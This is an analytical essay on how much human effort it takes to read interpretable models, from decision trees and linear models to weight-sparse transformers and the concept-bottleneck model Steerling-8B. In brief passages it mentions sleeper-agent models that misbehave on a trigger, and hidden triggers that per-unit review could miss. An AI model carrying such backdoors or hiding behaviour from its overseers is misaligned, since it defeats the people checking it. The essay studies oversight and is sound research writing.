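### Time per unit, allowing for missed faults

None of these studies timed how long a reader takes to find a fault, so they cannot supply the "hours per unit" in the labour equation. They do bear on "readers per unit". If each reader independently catches a share *p* of the faults, the chance that at least one of *n* readers catches a given fault is:

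*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each reader has a one-in-four chance of noticing a fault, as in the census study, two readers would catch 44% of the faults and eight would catch 90%. In the earlier example, the small organisation had 2,000 rules a year to read, and two readers spending two minutes each on every rule took 133 hours. Eight readers would take about 533 hours. One person in 11 noticed the employer listed under three names, and a 90% chance of catching a fault that hard to see would take 25 readers.

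These figures are rough because the sample was only eleven people, five of whom were not using a readable model. Readers with the same training probably miss the same things, so the true number could be higher. It could also be lower if someone told the readers to look for faults and gave them better graphs.

Giving each reader more time may take fewer resources than adding readers. The third apartment experiment suggests one way to do this: have reviewers judge each case before they open the model, though they then have to go through every case twice. The extra time soon becomes impractical when there are many items to review. In *DECODE* (2026), three interpretability researchers spent up to three hours each diagnosing faulty machine-written descriptions of 16,384 features, which are patterns that a separate tool picks out of a language model's activity. Looking at every feature once in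 that time would have left each researcher about two thirds of a second per feature. They inspected a selection, and software extended their judgements to the rest.

An organisation that wants a realistic estimate of review time could plant faults in its own models, as Kaur and colleagues did, and record how long its reviewers take and what share of the faults they find. Until someone does this for readable models, the seconds per line from the timed experiments give only a lower bound on review time.

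## Does the labour grow with the size of the model or the difficulty of its task?

The labour grows with both, at rates that depend on what the reader wants to know. A reader can follow one prediction quickly even in a very large model. Reading the whole model takes longer the more units it has, and the time rises much faster than the number of units if the reader also has to check how they affect one another. The difficulty of the task sets a minimum time for a complete reading, because the model has to contain the information the task requires and the reader has to cover all of it.

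### One path or the whole tree

Lipton noticed that a decision tree can grow much faster than the time it takes to use it. In a balanced tree of yes-or-no tests, each extra level adds one test to every path but doubles the number of end points:

*end points = 2ᵈ, for a tree that is d tests deep*

A tree 10 tests deep has 1,024 end points, and a tree 20 tests deep has 1,048,576. At one second per test, tracing a prediction takes 10 seconds in the smaller tree and 20 seconds in the larger one. But judging every end point at two minutes each, the figure in the labour equation's example, would take 34 hours for the smaller tree and about 35,000 hours for the larger one, or 18 years of one person's working time.

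Unlike a decision tree, a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs uses all of them for every prediction, so a reader tracing one case must go through the entire model. The same is true of an ordinary neural network, in which nearly every connection takes part in every output. Even so, Lipton points out that a compact neural network could be easier to follow than a sufficiently deep tree.

### Three ways the work can grow

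The number of checks depends on whether a reader can judge the units one at a time. If so, *n* units require *n* checks. They require *n(n − 1)/2* checks if the reader must compare every pair, and 2ⁿ if any combination might matter.

| Units | Each unit alone | Every pair | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 | about 1.1 quadrillion |
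| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At two minutes per check, a person would need 100 minutes to judge 50 units one at a time, about 41 hours to judge every pair, and over four billion years to judge every combination.

An overseer can go through the units one at a time to check whether each rule makes medical sense, or whether any rule mentions race. The pneumonia researchers, for example, could see the odd asthma pattern on a single graph. To check whether two rules contradict each other, or whether two inputs record the same fact, the overseer has to compare pairs. The exponential column applies when the overseer wants to rule out a hidden trigger, which is a set of facts that look harmless separately but together produce a bad output.

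The labour equation assumes that labour grows linearly with the size of the model. If the two readers in its example had to compare every pair of rules within each model, they would need about 3,270 hours a year instead of 133.

Builders can remove some of this work in advance. The pneumonia model used 46 facts, which could form 1,035 pairs, but it had terms for only ten of these pairs and none for larger groups. A reader therefore knows, without checking, that no three facts have a joint effect on the risk score beyond the sum of their single and paired terms. If three facts do combine to endanger a patient, however, the model cannot represent that effect.

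### Questions that stay hard in a readable model

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared how much work a computer needs to answer questions about linear models (weighted sums with a cut-off), decision trees and neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) extended the comparison to questions about a model's behaviour on all inputs. The table applies their questions to a model that grants or refuses loans. The last row comes from the 2024 paper and the others from the 2020 paper.

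| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few facts about this applicant would have to change to reverse the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts settle the decision, whatever the others are? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Of all possible applicants who share certain facts, how many get a loan? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |
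| Which facts can ever affect anyone's decision? | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |

P stands for polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square or cube. For an NP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but with every known method of finding one, the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power in the worst cases. A coNP-complete question is the reverse, in that a computer can quickly check a counterexample proving that the answer is no. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions, and the counting questions labelled #P-complete, are harder still.

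Neural networks do worst or joint worst in every row, as their reputation suggests, but the results for linear models and trees are more surprising. In a linear model, each fact adds a fixed amount to the applicant's score, so a computer can find the smallest sufficient set by taking the facts with the largest contributions first. In a tree, the importance of one fact depends on the others. For example, a tree might test income first and then refuse anyone with a missed payment, whatever their income. A refused applicant's path then contains two facts, but the missed payment alone is enough for refusal. A reader who follows the path gets a correct reason that is longer than necessary. A computer can check any one set of facts quickly, but to be sure of finding the shortest reason it may have to search through about a million sets for 20 facts and about 10³⁰ for 100 facts.

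When the question is which inputs matter in any case at all, the tree becomes the easier model. Bassan and colleagues prove that only one smallest set of inputs settles every case, whereas a single case can have exponentially many minimal reasons. For a tree, a computer can find that set by comparing pairs of end points. A computer can compare the 523,776 pairs in a tree with 1,024 end points almost at once, but a person taking one second per pair would need about 145 hours. In this theory, "easy" means easy for a machine, so an easy task may still be hopeless for a human reader.

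The linear model is hard to check here because a weight can be visible in the formula and still never affect a decision. A lender might refuse anyone with 15 or more points, where three facts are worth 10 points each and a fourth is worth 1. The first three can total 0, 10, 20 or 30, so the extra point never changes a decision. If the cut-off were 11 points, the fourth fact would decide the outcome for everyone with exactly one of the others. With many uneven weights, finding out whether a small one can ever change a decision means searching through the possible totals of the rest. An overseer who wants to be sure that a loan model ignores gender can avoid the search by requiring that gender not appear in the formula, which takes one look to confirm. Other inputs could still stand in for gender.

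Combining readable models can make the result hard to interpret. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied groups of models that vote on each decision. Questions that a computer can answer easily about one linear model become hard with just two. A small number of decision trees remains manageable, but a large number does not, even if each tree is tiny. Splitting a large model into small ones therefore helps less than one might hope if they all vote on the same decision.

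These results all describe worst cases, and a particular model may be much easier to analyse than the worst of its type. Barceló and colleagues show that the counting question for linear models becomes manageable when the weights are small whole numbers. They also say that their measure is only a stand-in for what people mean by interpretability. I'd treat it more as a warning than as a ranking, because patient reading won't answer a question that is too hard for a computer.

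### Understanding and the length of a proof

Reading a model can sometimes replace an exponential amount of testing with much less work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

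The researchers worked out how the models pick the largest number. A component called an attention head gives each number a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in the number's size, and copies the number with the most weight. The researchers then used this understanding to devise 102 ways of proving that a model's accuracy is at least a certain figure. They measured a proof's length roughly by the number of calculations a computer needs to complete it.

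| Method of proof | Calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every possible input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Split the model into its main parts and check fewer cases | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the parts, using what the researchers know of the mechanism | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Simplify two of the parts still further | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 28.3% |

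There are 16.8 million possible inputs, but the 95.3% proof takes far fewer calculations because, given how these models work, a model that gets certain sequences of at most three different numbers right must also get more varied sequences right. The shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations and assume the worst about whatever the approximations leave out, so they guarantee a lower accuracy even though the models are just as accurate. At a similar proof length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that matched the approximation more closely.

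Understanding how a model works saves more calculations as the problem grows. If the list had eight numbers instead of four, running every input would take about 34 million times as many calculations, while the published growth formula for the 95.3% method implies only about four times as many. This is the best mathematical evidence that knowing how a model works can save labour.

The method saves computer time, but the researchers had to design the proofs. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), the main obstacle to using it on larger models was that somebody had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. The paper proposes building proofs from a crosscoder, a separate tool that breaks a network's activity into a list of features. So far, the errors are too large for the proofs to guarantee anything useful about a whole model.

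Gross and colleagues had already met this problem when they approximated several parts at once and assumed the worst about how the small errors combined. Their estimate of the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't build up. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses automatic verification tools to prove properties of circuits, the small sets of parts that carry out one behaviour. Those tools are improving quickly but cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

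### How much information the task needs

Each of those small transformers has 8,320 weights, going by its published dimensions, yet its task is simply to pick the largest number. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how long a description must be. But "it picks the largest number" is wrong for about 0.08% of inputs, or roughly 13,000, and a completely faithful description of the model would have to account for every one.

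Other tasks have no short description. A model that predicts whether any two of 1,000 drugs are dangerous together has to cover 499,500 pairs. If the drugs fall into 20 classes and the danger depends only on the classes, a reader has to check 1,000 class labels and 210 combinations of classes, which takes about 40 hours at two minutes each. If the dangers follow no pattern, the reader has to check every pair, which takes 16,650 hours at the same rate. Both versions could be equally accurate and well laid out. The difference in reading time comes from the pharmacology, so changing the format can't remove it.

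*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) states this idea mathematically. The Kolmogorov complexity of a model's behaviour is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Any explanation with a lower complexity must differ from the model on some input, since otherwise it would be a shorter program for the same behaviour. Rudin used much the same argument against separate explanations, but it also applies to readable models, which can't be shorter than their behaviour requires.

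Rao also shows that for functions that change smoothly, the complexity of an accurate explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If ten points are enough to specify a curve for one input, a surface for two inputs may need 100, and a function of ten inputs may need ten billion. A model that adds up ten separate curves needs only 100 points, but it is accurate only if the task can be broken down into such a sum.

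Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring accuracy into the argument. Leaving out some small terms, they prove that:

*average surprise + average length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the right answer*

Surprise is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. An answer's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. If the answers are complex and the model predicts them well, any completely faithful explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that designers of AI governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete and aim to explain the parts that matter for the application.

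Their conclusion seems sensible, but the inequality supports it less than it appears to. A yes-or-no answer takes only one bit, so the inequality places almost no limit on explanations of the loan or arrest models. The limit is low even for long answers. If a model always gives the same output for a given input, a copy of that output can count as a completely faithful explanation under their definition, although it reveals nothing about how the model produced it. Rao's argument about the whole model matters more for an overseer who wants global reading.

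Neither theorem gives the labour in hours. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and Suzuki and Wang see little hope of calculating their version for a real task. Some tasks that now require enormous models may have much shorter solutions that nobody has found. Suzuki and Wang think this unlikely for language, because programs wrote text poorly until large models arrived.

### Reading only the parts that matter

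Supporters of readable models reasonably reply that nobody needs to read everything. If a model consists of clearly separated modules, a reader can learn how it is organised and then go to the part that matters. In the drug example, a pharmacist worried about one blood thinner has to check 999 pairs, which takes 33 hours, compared with 16,650 for the whole model. Adding unrelated information elsewhere in the model would not lengthen that check.

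This works for questions the overseer already has in mind, but someone looking for unknown faults doesn't know which module to open. Even a narrow question requires some knowledge of how the modules connect, because the pharmacist also needs to be sure that nothing elsewhere in the model can override the entries for the blood thinner. Building the modules by hand could take more work than it saves, so the reply depends on training methods that produce the separation automatically.

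*Interactions between crosscoder features* gives some evidence of how separate the parts of existing models are. In a small story-writing model, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total feature input at a typical neuron. Penalising overlap while training the crosscoder raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's activity, but higher shares reduced accuracy. The penalty made the description of the model tidier but did not make the model itself more modular. The paper also reports early results showing significant interactions between features in "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A reader who inspected each feature separately could miss that kind of behaviour.

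Another way to reduce reading is to build a model that uses only a few inputs for each case. *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of such models called InterpretCC. In the simplest version, one neural network selects the inputs that seem relevant to a case, and another predicts the outcome from those inputs alone. When the models predicted whether students would pass an online course, they used about 10% of the 45 available inputs, or four or five per student. A teacher can read such a list in seconds. In a survey of 56 teachers, the simplest version got higher overall ratings than two other readable designs.

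The number of inputs the model needs depends on the task. For breast cancer diagnosis, it used about 40% of 30 measurements and was right 78% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary neural network. Swamy and colleagues suggest that accurate diagnosis needs more of the measurements. A version that selected whole groups of measurements was right 95% of the time. For short extracts from film reviews, the model used about 60% of the words. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that if every input matters equally, the model can't offer a short list of inputs.

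Each short list also covers only one case. There are more than 1.2 million ways to choose five facts out of 45, and the selecting network uses all 45 to make its choice. Swamy and colleagues deliberately left that network opaque because they think users want to know which facts the model used more than why it selected them. That may be true of a teacher with one struggling student, but a school authority that wants to know how the model will treat next year's students would also need to understand how it selects facts.

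## How much work is it to read a language model with few connections?

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) that they needed roughly a day to understand nine connections in a small language model. They had trained the model to be readable and picked a behaviour that looked simple. The day included checking the model as well as following it, unlike the seconds per line in the timed experiments.

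### Training a network with most of its connections missing

The neurons in a neural network pass their results to one another through connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. In an ordinary ("dense") language model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so a neuron takes input from thousands of others. Most neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label.

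A weight-sparse transformer is a language model trained with almost all its weights set to zero. A zero weight has no effect, so there is no connection to read. Gao and colleagues start with a dense network and train it in the usual way, making many small changes to its weights that improve its predictions. After each change, they keep only the largest weights in every matrix (a grid of weights between two sets of neurons) and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the share they keep over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. At that level, a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, a typical width for these models, would have about 4,200 nonzero weights out of 4.2 million.

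The models learn to predict the next token, a short piece of text, in Python code. Each model keeps one dense part, a table of how strongly each token predicts each possible next token. Gao and colleagues added it so that the sparse connections would not have to memorise common pairs. Each entry is easy to understand, but with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens the table has about 4.2 million entries, and anyone reading the complete model would have to read those too.

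### Cutting the model down to one behaviour

Gao and colleagues looked for circuits that each carry out one behaviour, instead of trying to read a whole model. To find them, they wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one task, it must close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string of text.

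A program then prunes the model for each task by searching for the smallest set of nodes that still does the task to a fixed standard, roughly equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 86%. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which a layer reads and writes information. The program can switch off any node by freezing it at its average value over the training text, so that it no longer carries information about the current input.

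Gao and colleagues tested the circuit by ablation, which means switching off parts of a network, here by freezing them, to see what changes. The model could still do the task when they froze everything outside the circuit, but it did the task badly when they froze only the circuit.

The same search on dense models that predicted Python about equally well found circuits roughly 16 times larger than those in the sparse models. If reading time is proportional to circuit size, a circuit that takes one day to read in a sparse model would take about three working weeks in a dense one. The true difference in reading time is probably larger, because neurons in dense models are also harder to label.

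### How the model closes a string

In Python, text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. After `print("hello`, for example, the model should predict a double mark. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections, and a reader can follow it in four steps:

1. At the opening quotation mark, the model writes a signal to one channel for a single mark or to another for a double mark.
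2. Two neurons in the first layer combine these signals. The "quote detector" is positive for either kind of mark, while the "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, an attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark, skips the words in between, and copies the classifier's value.
4. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

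Anyone who knows these steps can work out the model's answer in seconds. Most of the researcher's day presumably went into establishing that the steps were right. That work included removing leftover nodes that the pruning program had missed, and testing each node's description by changing the node's value and observing the output.

The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. The researchers did not describe what the other 32 do. When they checked the nodes on the wider training text, some always responded to the same thing and others did not. A label such as "quote detector" may therefore correctly describe what a node does in this task but leave out what it does elsewhere in the model's work.

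### Three circuits in three days

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, taken from two models and chosen because they seemed simple. Each took "roughly a researcher-day".

| Behaviour | Connections of the main components to the rest of the network | Researchers' verdict on their account |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 41, of which the task uses 9 | Confident |
| Counting how deeply lists are nested | 283, plus 1,217 from parts left out of the account | Reasonably confident |
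| Remembering the type of a variable | 100 | A partial account that they believe is right |

The list-counting circuit is the best evidence that this reading is worth the time. A Python list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets instead of one. The model estimates the depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two of them among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 tokens give only 0.02. The complete model predicted too few brackets on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Stray brackets in a comment caused the opposite error on a flat list. Ordinary testing might have found these faults eventually, but the researchers knew which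 inputs to try from reading the circuit.

The day's work on that circuit produced an account that leaves out 59 smaller parts. To get a clean description, the researchers also had to merge some parts that seemed redundant. They warn that merging can hide cases where a part does two jobs at once.

They also considered whether someone could find such circuits just by following the connections, without knowing the task in advance, as an overseer looking for unknown behaviours would have to do. They are optimistic about the string circuit but expect the other two to be difficult to find this way.

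### From nine connections to ten million

The string circuit gives a value for "hours per unit" in the labour equation, with a connection as the unit. Nine connections in an eight-hour day is about 53 minutes each, or 27 times the two minutes per rule in the earlier example. At that rate:

*researcher-days = nonzero connections ÷ 9*

| Connections | Researcher-days | Years for one person (240 working days a year) |
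|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | – |
| 20,000 | about 2,200 | about 9 |
| 10 million | about 1.1 million | about 4,600 |

The middle row is in the range of small sparse models, which have tens of thousands of nonzero weights (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*). Ten million is close to the size at which Gao and colleagues had difficulty. The calculation assumes that every connection takes as long to read as those in the string circuit, that nothing learned about one circuit helps with the next, and that people do all the work.

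Some of these assumptions make the estimate too high. Circuits share parts, so a reader who has identified a quote detector in one circuit doesn't have to identify it again in the next. Researchers would also get faster with practice. Many connections hardly matter. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim switched off weights one at a time and found that the effects differed by a factor of more than 1,000, with the weakest close to zero. A reader could skip the weak ones, at the risk of missing a connection that matters only on rare inputs.

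Automation would also lower the figure. Programs already find circuits, and AI systems can write tested descriptions of some individual weights. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that explaining a circuit is still largely manual. Their AI agents correctly described the overall task of up to 83% of 84 small test circuits, but often failed when they had to check their own hypotheses.

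Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Gao and colleagues chose easy circuits. Their simplified diagram of the list-counting circuit has only four connections, and counting only those would more than double the estimated time per connection. They explained what each connection does in one task, but global reading requires knowing what it does on all inputs. If the reader must also check how connections combine, the work grows faster than the number of connections. The estimate also covers only one reader and one version of the model.

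Readers may not be able to reuse their work on the next version of a model. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one network, with about 416 million weights, to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The circuits they extracted from a dense version and a 75% sparse version shared few groups of connections, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. The overlap looked much higher when they compared attention heads, but it fell sharply once they broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. Successive versions of one model may well differ less than a dense and a sparse version do, but someone would have to show that before readers could safely skip the new version.

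The errors run in both directions, so the true figure could be well above or below the estimate. But even if reuse and automation together removed 99% of the work, the larger model's ten million connections would still take about 11,000 researcher-days, or a year's work for 46 people. With the same saving, the 20,000-connection model would take about 22 researcher-days.

### When a readable circuit is wrong

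A small, readable circuit can still misdescribe the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and repeated the main experiment. On two of three language tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only some of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

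Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The program found a circuit that got more than 95% right with about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for choosing correctly between "he" and "she". The nonsense circuit's larger size is somewhat reassuring, but the model had no reason to have learned this behaviour.

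Another test used sentences about two people that end in "him" or "her", where the pronoun refers to the person named first. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Drori pruned the same model 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that did the task well enough. Many of them failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those cases right, so it must have been using a different method. A researcher could have spent a day reading one of these failed circuits and ended up with a clear but wrong account of the model.

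A commenter on Drori's post suggests that this happens because a pruning program, with thousands of nodes to choose from, can switch off parts whose effects cancel out in just the way needed to give the right answer. Drori found another cause. The model rescales its signals before the output, and in a pruned model this step can amplify a weak leftover signal until it determines the answer. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its original level, the circuits became much larger.

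These results do not transfer directly to the OpenAI circuits. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values. Drori thinks using averages might have been more faithful, but the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes. At the string circuit's rate of 12 nodes a day, reading a circuit for this very simple skill would take more than eight days. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

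Gao and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, requires that the result stay the same when an irrelevant node is given any value it takes in normal use. They found this much harder to satisfy than freezing nodes at their averages. Their own tests, such as the long lists, still support their conclusions because they ran them on the complete model.

### Hours per prompt in an ordinary model

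Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a comparable figure for a dense commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company's researchers used a separate tool to break the model's activity into recognisable concepts and trace how these led to an answer. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated the concept of Texas and then arrived at Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model, its answer changed to Sacramento.

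Understanding such a trace took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words, and the trace captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Each trace explains one prompt, whereas a researcher-day of work on the string circuit covers every input of its type. If "a few hours" means three, understanding traces for 1,000 prompts would take 3,000 hours. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku can do far more than close quotation marks, and no weight-sparse model of similar ability exists.

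Older methods were even slower. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that circuit analysis has typically taken several researchers and a lot of time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the "interpretability labor bottleneck" the field's most pressing challenge.

### Wider models and the cost of training them

When Gao and colleagues widened their sparse models while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, the predictions improved and the circuits became easier to read. In a wider model, each neuron has fewer connections, and there are more possible places to put them. At a fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

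Fixing the number of connections helps with global reading, because a wider model has no more connections to read. But the researchers measured readability by average circuit size across their 20 tasks, which reflects the work of reading one behaviour. A more capable model has more behaviours to read, and the average leaves out that extra work.

Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit that the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists as unresolved. They also found that, on harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that had other functions too, though much less than in dense models.

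Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Modern AI chips do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on blocks but only about 60 trillion on other arithmetic. Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips could not close the gap, because they would need extra wiring to fetch each weight separately. Training takes extra computing because the program must calculate a possible change for every weight, including the zeros, before it can select which weights to keep.

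They conclude that nobody will be able to build the most capable models this way. In an online note, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes having to train a new, readable model as a downside of the method. The team accepts this because the circuits are so clean.

### Reading a sparse model to learn about a dense one

One way around this problem is to keep the dense model and train a sparse one to match it. Gao and colleagues connect the two with "bridges", which translate the activity at each layer of one model into the corresponding activity in the other. In one test, they found the part of a sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation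 mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

A sparse model used in this way is a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, so Rudin's objection to such explanations applies. Reading time stays about the same, and someone also has to check that the sparse model matches the dense one.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require training a second model. It approximates a dense model's weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones and searches those for circuits. The method worked on single matrices in models with up to 27 billion weights, and on all 48 targeted matrices in the much smaller GPT-2 Small. It usually needed fewer connections than rival methods to reproduce a behaviour. The sparse matrices are an approximation, so they raise the same concern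 as bridges.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Their small story-writing model has 8,192 neurons in each of its five layers, but at most eight per layer can be active at a time. For 14 of 15 test prompts, they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that almost fully reproduced the prediction. The median circuit had 12 neurons. Each circuit explains only one prompt, and they found it by setting all other neurons to zero, the procedure that gave Drori misleading results.

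None of these three projects reports how long people took to read the results. Gao and colleagues suggest saving effort by training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing harmful requests. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect the circuits for complex behaviours in capable models to be extremely large. They think people may need automated tools to understand these circuits. Sparse circuits could help such tools by giving them simpler pieces to describe. Gao and colleagues also accept that some complex behaviours may have no simple description.

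## How much is there to check in a language model built on named concepts?

The concept names in Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, label topics that the model uses to choose its words. Three people could each check every name in about 1,690 hours of combined work, which is less than one person's working year. At the pace of OpenAI's researchers, the same hours would cover about 1,900 connections in a weight-sparse transformer. Checking all the names is feasible, but it leaves out the three quarters of the model's concepts that have no names, and the neural network that determines which concepts apply.

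### A layer of concepts before the output

A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes a model base its predictions on a list of concepts. In the knee X-ray model that experts corrected, the concepts were medical, and a doctor could check whether the model had recognised the right ones. A general language model needs a much longer list because it has to handle text on many more subjects.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how the company built Steerling-8B with such a list. For each position in a text, a language model computes a long row of numbers, called the hidden state, and turns it into a score for every token it could produce there. The higher the score, the more likely the token. Steerling splits its hidden state into three parts before it computes the scores:

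*hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual*

The known concepts are 33,732 named ones that Guide Labs fixed before training. The unknown concepts are 101,196 further patterns, three for every known concept, which the model learned without being given names for them. The residual is whatever the concepts fail to capture. The last step only multiplies and adds, so every score splits the same way:

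*score of a token = k·w + u·w + r·w*

Here *k*, *u* and *r* are the three parts of the hidden state, and *w* is the row of weights for that token. In the first two terms, each concept contributes its activation (how strongly the model detects it, from 0 to 1) multiplied by a fixed number for how much the concept favours the token. Here is an invented example for the token "antibiotics" after "For her pneumonia, the doctor prescribed".

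| Part of the hidden state | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: treating infections | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Known: formal tone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Known: sport | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Unknown concept 51,207 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Residual | – | – | 0.7 |
| Score | | | 5.5 |

The sum is exact, whereas LIME and SHAP only approximate a model from outside. But it would be exact however badly the concepts fitted, because the residual is defined as the difference between the total and the concepts' contributions. The size of the residual therefore matters more than the exactness. In the example, the known concepts together contribute 3.6, the unknown concept 1.2 and the residual 0.7, so the concepts account for 4.8 out of 5.5, or 87%.

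Guide Labs reports that known and unknown concepts together account for an average of 87.6% of a prediction in Steerling, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. An overseer cannot tell from this figure how much of a prediction the named concepts alone account for.

A small residual can still determine which word the model outputs. If "rest" scored 5.0 in the example with no contribution from the residual, it would outscore "antibiotics" once the residual was removed. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is reassuring about typical cases. But when Guide Labs trained a smaller model without a residual, the model's predictions were clearly worse from the start and never caught up, so the company kept the residual.

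Unlike weight-sparse training, the concept layer otherwise has only minor drawbacks. Guide Labs trained models with and without it at several sizes and found a small gap in prediction quality that did not widen as the models grew. Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Llama 2 7B, trained with about twice as much computation as Steerling, scored 48.2%, and Llama 3 8B, trained with about 16 times as much, scored 60.0%. Both Llama models are small and at least two years old, so nobody yet knows how the design would perform in a leading model.

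### Where 33,732 names came from

No group of people could have written the list by hand in a reasonable time. Guide Labs had language models do most of it:

1. A program cut 6.6 million documents into nearly 44 million chunks, most of them a few sentences long. Mistral Small 3.1, a language model from the French company Mistral, gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags, such as "video games" or "informative". This produced about 14 million different tags.
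2. Another program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups of similar meaning. Mistral's model rated how well each group hung together, and Guide Labs threw out about 17,000 groups.
3. The same model read 50 to 100 tags from each remaining group and wrote a name of up to six words and a one-sentence description.
4. Guide Labs merged near-duplicates in several rounds, which left about 33,606 names.

The other 126 names came from fixed lists: about 80 tones of writing, 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups and eight categories relevant to alignment. Science accounts for 38% of all the names, because the full list reflects the make-up of the training text. An overseer writing a list for inspection would probably choose a different balance, with far more than eight alignment categories.

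A smaller language model then applied the names to about 11 billion chunks of training text, and Steerling learned to recognise the concepts from those labels. A concept can go wrong even if its name makes sense, because the labelling model may attach it to the wrong passages or Steerling may learn something different from what the labels mean.

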